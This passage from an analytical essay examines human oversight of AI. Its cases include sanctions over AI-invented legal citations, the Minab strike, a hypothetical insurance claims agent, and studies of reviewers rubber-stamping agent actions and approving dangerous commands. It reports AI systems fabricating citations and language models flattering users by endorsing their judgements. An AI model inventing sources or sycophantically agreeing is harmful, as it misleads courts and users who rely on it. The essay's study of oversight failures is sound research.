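| A lawyer named on the second motion by mistake | Knew nothing about either motion | Released |
| Butler Snow | Had warned its lawyers and required permission and checks since June 2023 | Released |
| The client | Unaware of the problem | No sanction |

Any of the three sanctioned lawyers could have prevented the filing. They had access to legal databases, and the court thought that even a spot check would have exposed the citations. By the standards of Sterz and colleagues, they had causal power, and they lacked knowledge only because they hadn't checked the citations. Cranford wasn't excused by not knowing that AI had been used, since he had to check the citations whatever their source.

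They failed to check the citations because each relied on someone else. Lunsford explained that his group expected the lawyer who added an authority to make sure it was accurate, so he would not have expected Cranford to check a senior colleague's additions. He gave the second motion less attention because Reeves had already reviewed it. As a result, nobody checked the citations in a motion with four names on it. The firm told the court that it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify what they sign, even if a senior lawyer sends it to them.

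Punishing all three lawyers equally is questionable. Reeves knew where the citations came from, knowingly ignored the policy, and asked the court not to punish his colleagues, who were careless about work they had reason to trust. But the court gave most weight to deterrence, and it makes sense to deter every lawyer who signs or supervises from relying on the others. It removed all three from the case because it considered fines ineffective, citing the many lawyers whom earlier fines had failed to deter.

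Butler Snow avoided a sanction partly because the motions concerned the exchange of evidence, which Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure doesn't cover. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a motion certifies that he has made reasonable inquiries, and his firm shares responsibility for a violation unless there are exceptional circumstances. The court instead had to use its inherent powers, which require bad faith or something equivalent, and it found that the firm had behaved reasonably. If Rule 11 had covered the motions, the firm might well have shared the sanction. The firm had a policy on AI, but it promised a compulsory check of all citations before filing only after the false ones had come to light.

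The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, nevertheless considers existing rules sufficient to deter misuse of AI. It decided against a special rule and reaffirmed that view in a 2026 opinion.

### How other courts divided the blame

Courts disagree about whether to sanction lawyers who had little opportunity to check a filing. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules through AI-generated citations but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, had received the document at the last minute but took responsibility. The Alabama court cites a stricter decision from Wyoming, where the court sanctioned lawyers for letting a colleague use their signatures, even though they had not received the motions before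 filing.

That strictness is easier to accept when a lawyer has given up control voluntarily. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* describes a New York lawyer who let other people use his login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One filing still contained a chatbot's sentence introducing a "more coherent version of the text". The court imposed a financial penalty on him and his client jointly.

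Clients can also be harmed by errors they could hardly have checked. In another New York case, described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed more false citations after the court challenged him. In February 2026 the court entered a default judgment against his client. The lawyer was ordered in October to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The client had chosen the lawyer, but the account does not suggest that it had any part in the citations. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that a judge in Mississippi found the same misconduct on both sides of a dispute over legal fees and disqualified lawyers for both.

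These cases are no longer rare. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of them, which grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases* (2025). The blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports 1,545 cases by 4 June 2026. The list therefore grew by about three cases a day in the first period and about five a day in the second. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin counts cases in which generative AI produced invented material, usually citations, and says that deciding which cases to include takes some judgement. The list also includes people who represented themselves, so not all of the cases involve errors by lawyers.

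Specialised legal research tools, which retrieve real documents before they answer, reduce the problem of invented or false material, but their answers still need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found such material in 17 to 33 per cent of these tools' answers.

### The school in Minab

The Alabama court could reconstruct every step from drafts, emails and sworn statements. The public has almost no comparable records of the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes how Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and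 excessive reliance on AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

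Each explanation in the press points to different people. If the intelligence was outdated, investigators first need to ask who maintained the information about the site. If officers ignored warnings, investigators need to know who received them and whether that person could still have stopped the strike. If people relied too much on AI, responsibility extends to the commanders who set the pace. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

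Palantir's denial is hard to assess while the evidence remains unpublished. Amodei's statement says that a human decides, but not what that person saw or how much time there was to question it. To answer these questions, the Pentagon would have to publish the date of the images, the system's output and the names or roles of those who approved the target. The victims' families are unlikely to obtain these records through an American court, because US law largely bars claims against the government over combat operations.

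It is therefore too early to say that AI caused the deaths, or that a particular officer did.

### Does blame follow control?

Blame matched control fairly closely in *Johnson v. Dunn*, at least among the individual lawyers. The match was weaker in the mock trials, where a radiologist's liability depended partly on whether the AI turned out to be right, and in the survey on clinical notes, where few patients thought of blaming the hospital. The default judgment in New York went against a client who had no evident control over the citations. Nobody outside the investigation can yet compare blame with control in the Minab case. People who set workloads and buy systems seem to escape blame most easily, which fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. But participants in most of the experiments were asked only about the doctor, so the results can't show how jurors would divide blame if the hospital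 were also on trial.

There is a good argument for holding the signer firmly liable anyway. If Cranford had expected to answer personally for every citation, he would have had a strong reason to take a few minutes to look them up, whatever his group's customs were. Excusing anyone who trusted a colleague encourages others to do the same. The experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* support this, since people who shared a checking task made less effort only when they didn't expect feedback on their own work. Under a clear rule, an injured person also knows whom to sue without first having to work out how a large organisation divided the work.

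The growing list of invented citations doesn't show that sanctions fail to deter lawyers, because far more people now use AI to write legal documents and nobody counts the lawyers who checked their citations for fear of a sanction.

But the argument relies on features of legal citations that many other decisions lack. A lawyer can find out within minutes whether a case exists, and can refuse to file until he has checked. A radiologist can't look up whether a faint spot is a bleed, so the threat of liability may make her agree with the software more often. Fear of a lawsuit doesn't give a caseworker with 63 seconds per file any more time. If she alone is liable for her mistakes, her employer saves money by giving her too many files.

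Rule 11 is a better model because it makes the signer responsible, and normally the signer's firm too. This gives the signer a reason to check the work, and the firm a reason to allow time for the check and require it before filing.

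## What can be done where no individual reviewer could do the job?

Liability gives lawyers a reason to check citations, and it works because they can look them up. But even the most diligent reviewer cannot catch some other errors by looking at one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight may sometimes not be humanly possible. An employer then needs to do something other than find a better reviewer.

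### Where case-by-case review fails

Some errors are visible only across many cases. Suppose a benefit office's system refuses 12 per cent of applicants from one district and 8 per cent of similar applicants from another. Each refusal may look defensible on its own. Someone would have to compare about 880 applicants from each district to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A caseworker who kept a tally and saw 20 applicants a week from each district would need ten months to reach that number. An analyst with the figures from 50 such caseworkers would have enough cases in a week.

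Volume can also rule out review. If a bank screens ten million card payments a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each, the bank would need about 12,000 people working seven hours a day. Review is possible at the benefit office with 400 files a day, where five caseworkers could check them properly, but the office has chosen not to pay for it.

A system may also be better at the task than its reviewer. She can still check its work unless judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it, as with a faint spot on a scan. In that case, a hospital learns more from what later happens to its patients than from a radiologist's opinion of each output.

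AI agents combine several of these difficulties. An agent receives a goal, plans the steps and carries them out itself, using tools such as databases and email. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the user delegates discretion as well as action, because the agent also chooses the procedure.

### A claims file in thirty steps

Suppose a pipe bursts on 28 April 2026 and floods a kitchen. On 1 May, the owner's home insurance renews on new terms, which exclude damage from pipes more than 30 years old. She files her claim a week later, and the insurer's agent assembles the file:

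| Steps | What the agent does | What the claims adjuster sees at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Opens the claim, reads the emails and photographs | A short description of the damage |
| 6 | Retrieves the policy, in the version of 1 May | "Policy valid" |
| 7–13 | Requests and reads the plumber's report | "Pipe installed in 1988" |
| 14–22 | Compares the report with the policy | The exclusion, quoted correctly |
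| 23–29 | Estimates the damage, checks for fraud, drafts a letter | "€18,400 claimed, €0 payable" and the letter |
| 30 | Asks for approval | A button |

The adjuster has four minutes. She confirms that the exclusion exists and that the plumber gives 1988 as the year, and she approves the refusal. But the old terms, which had no such exclusion, applied on the day of the flood. The mistake occurred at step 6, and the only intervention point comes 24 steps later, when everything on her screen follows correctly from that mistake.

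She could instead check all 30 steps, but at two minutes each this would take an hour, perhaps as long as assembling the file herself. A more reliable agent would still leave mistakes in some files. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, the chance rises to 97 per cent, so about 3 files in 100 would still contain a mistake. Real errors aren't independent, and an agent may notice and repair some of its own, so these figures only illustrate how small error rates accumulate.

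Real logs are no easier to read. Passi and Singh describe a system in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two city names, and the messages would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute for reading the log, because its explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

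A correct result doesn't prove that the steps were sound. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. Because that fly happened to be typical, the result fell within the accepted range, and the researchers found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps. An insurer that audited only final amounts would miss a faulty method until a less typical claim produced a wrong amount.

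The insurer could easily have prevented the kitchen error. Ordinary software could have compared the date of the damage with the date of the policy, or the agent could have stopped at step 6 and shown the adjuster both dates. But someone would have had to realise beforehand that step 6 mattered, and nobody can anticipate every mistake.

### How people approve and interrupt agents

Most of the 2026 data come from programming, where researchers can test whether an agent's work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

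Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. Where they missed it, 79 per cent of their confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but people who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If it holds up, an insurer can't expect one visible failure to keep its adjusters alert for long.

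In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects, 11,429 reviews in all. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while their comments on the code became 22 per cent less frequent. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

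Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best. But the agents also received updates during those months, and nobody measured the quality of their code. If the code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments was partly reasonable.

Approval also depends on what the agent asks. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests to carry out a single action but reject 39 per cent of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most single actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But when Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 per cent of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.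 An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers had no project of their own to lose. The comparison also doesn't show how often the testers or the check would have stopped a harmless command.

On this evidence, asking the adjuster to approve all 30 steps would probably not protect the kitchen's owner. Showing her the plan before the agent starts, including the policy version it will use, looks more promising.

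Experienced users may already be moving from approving each action to watching for trouble. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that they let Claude Code approve its own actions more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. This may be a better use of attention than clicking through requests. But someone has to keep watching, and the longest sessions now last more than 45 minutes, which is longer than Bainbridge thought anyone could watch effectively for rare events.

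### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while judging what the agent does for her. Plans, tool calls and reasoning appear faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts, such as treating a summary's fluency as a sign of accuracy. She also gets less practice because the agent does the work, and as her skill declines, errors become harder for her to spot.

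Developers can unintentionally make this worse by counting approvals as successes and training the agent on them. The training then favours whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. Reviewers scrutinise these better-looking files even less, which produces more approvals to train on.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The evidence for lost skills is real but contested, and some of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns essay writing or consists of developers' own reports. They present the training loop as a possibility and give no example of an agent that has gone through it. Critics may also say that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The distinction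 is fair, but experienced Claude Code users are working with an agent, and their interruptions look like adaptation.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, some for developers and others for the organisations that use agents. Applied to the insurer, they might look like this:

| Group | Proposal | Possible use in claims handling |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Explicit verification before consequential actions | The adjuster confirms the policy version before the agent applies an exclusion |
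| Decision design | Human approval only where judgement matters, machine checks elsewhere | Software compares dates, and the adjuster decides disputed causes of damage |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, tracking of review times | Occasional test files with the wrong policy version |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI | Each adjuster assembles one file a week by hand |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | No adjuster reviews agents' files all day |
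| Role design | No output targets, and no reviewers who gain from approval | Pay doesn't depend on the number of files closed |

Mitchell and colleagues concede that behavioural monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data to evaluate staff. They recommend combining remedies because no single one is enough. That seems right, but nobody has tested the combination, and most of the remedies take up time that the insurer bought the agent to save. The remedies also work only for errors that an alert adjuster could see in one file, so they would not help her find a four-point gap between two districts.

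### Evidence before use

Other proposals start with the institution instead of the reviewer. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. He concluded that these policies rely on people to do things that, according to most research, people can't do reliably. He considers it worse that, as a side effect, a government can adopt a faulty tool because a human will supposedly catch its mistakes, and then blame the human.

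Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Under this rule, Poland's government would have had to show before 2014 that job-centre advisers corrected wrong categories under their actual workloads, which it probably could not have done.

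Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, as if the result would have the strengths of both. The combination has problems of its own, so they want the law to regulate the human and the machine as one system. This suggests that the evidence should be about how the two perform together. For the insurer, a regulator would test adjusters with the agent, at the normal caseload and on the real screen. The regulator could find that a different task would suit the adjuster better, such as talking to claimants before the agent starts.

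The two proposals complement each other: Green's rule determines when an institution must produce evidence, and the approach of Crootof and colleagues determines what it has to test. Both are demanding. Green writes about governments. A private insurer has no electorate to approve its software, so a regulator would have to stand in for the public. The proposals also risk holding AI to a standard that existing practice never had to meet. Before the municipality considered a recruitment tool, its shortlist meetings left hardly any record, and nobody had to prove that the best candidates were chosen.

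### Distrust and conversation

In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the researcher Johann Laux noted that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. Laux has therefore proposed "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Citizens can reasonably trust a government partly because elections and courts are designed on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or self-interested. Laux thinks organisations should assume the same about overseers.

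He derives six principles from this: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability before courts, and transparency. An insurer could require reasons for refusals, let an adjuster's authority expire unless she passes a new test, and have two people decide large claims. A department other than the one that bought the agent would audit it. These principles are the most complete answer to the problem of incentives, which more training doesn't solve. But collective decisions can backfire, because people who share a check may each make less effort.

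In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that professionals' ability to oversee AI depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect, because they develop their expertise through these relationships. AI can weaken these relationships, since an adjuster who gets a confident answer from an AI has less reason to ask a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did.

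The kitchen claim shows the strength of this view. The owner may mention on the phone that the flood happened before her renewal, or two adjusters may notice over lunch that the new exclusion keeps appearing in their files. The German bank adviser also learned about the severance pay from a customer, and could not have learned about it from any log.

Relationships can also spread mistakes. In the Alabama case, nobody checked the citations because each lawyer trusted another. Banks isn't recommending that kind of trust, since she values criticism and conflict between colleagues, but a regulator can't easily inspect whether these happen. Laux's expiring mandates are easier to verify. An insurer probably needs both formal checks and conversations between colleagues, since formal checks find the problems someone has planned for and colleagues can raise others.

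### Full automation, or no AI

An organisation could also remove the reviewer, automate the decision, audit the results and let people appeal. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system may add errors, and one who approves everything catches none. Without a reviewer, the organisation has nobody in that role to blame for bad decisions, and it can spend the salary on auditors and on staff who hear appeals properly. Card payments suit this approach because the customer notices a declined payment at once and the bank can reverse the decision in minutes.

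Automated review can also return decisions to a person. When the automated check in Claude Code blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to go back to approving actions manually. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Alternatively, an organisation can decide not to use AI for a decision. Green argues that governments should reject an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is badly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, even if a human oversees it. The case for doing without AI is strongest where a mistake is irreversible and nobody would discover it. But the people who then decide make mistakes too. Most of the American judges who overrode a risk score did worse than the score. A benefit office that can't afford proper review of AI-prepared files may also be unable to prepare them by hand, and applicants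 would then wait longer for money they need.

### Drift, silence and unusual cases

Pre-approval alone doesn't catch later drift. If an insurer proves in January that its agent and adjusters work well together, and the provider updates the agent in June, Green's evidence would then describe a system that no longer exists. Approval could expire after an update or a fixed period, in line with Laux's periodic mandates, and the insurer could have experts re-examine a random sample of refusals each month. If 2 per cent of refusals are normally wrong, a sample of 400 will contain about 8 errors. Finding 16 would be a clear warning, even though no single adjuster would have seen more than one or two of them.

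Appeals are an even weaker source of information, because many people never learn that a decision wronged them. The kitchen's owner receives a letter that quotes a real clause from her current policy, and she would have to find the old terms and compare them to discover the mistake. A job candidate who falls below an automatic cut-off has nothing to compare. Green notes that people often receive no notice of automated decisions and no real opportunity to inspect or challenge them.

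Audits therefore have to include decisions that nobody challenged. Automation makes this easier because a system tends to repeat its mistakes in a searchable form. Once the insurer finds one file with the wrong policy version, it can list every claim for damage that occurred before a renewal, correct any errors and pay without waiting for appeals. The insurer can do this only if the agent logs which version it used.

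Removing a reviewer sacrifices individual judgement only if she was exercising any. Little is lost if she has 63 seconds per file and no contact with applicants. More is lost by removing an adviser who telephones customers, and a right to appeal is a poor replacement for him because it mainly helps people who know what to say and have the energy to say it. Green cites the view that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. For such decisions, someone should hear the person affected before the outcome takes effect.

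In some fields, an organisation can make human review manageable by automating decisions in only one direction. Suppose a benefit office lets its system approve applications alone but sends every proposed refusal to a caseworker. If the system would refuse 80 of the 400 daily files, one caseworker could spend five minutes on each and call applicants when something in their file is unexplained. Wrong approvals would cost the office money, but it could estimate how much through an audit. The same arrangement would not work in recruitment, where choosing one candidate means rejecting another, or in child protection, where wrongly closing a case can endanger a child.
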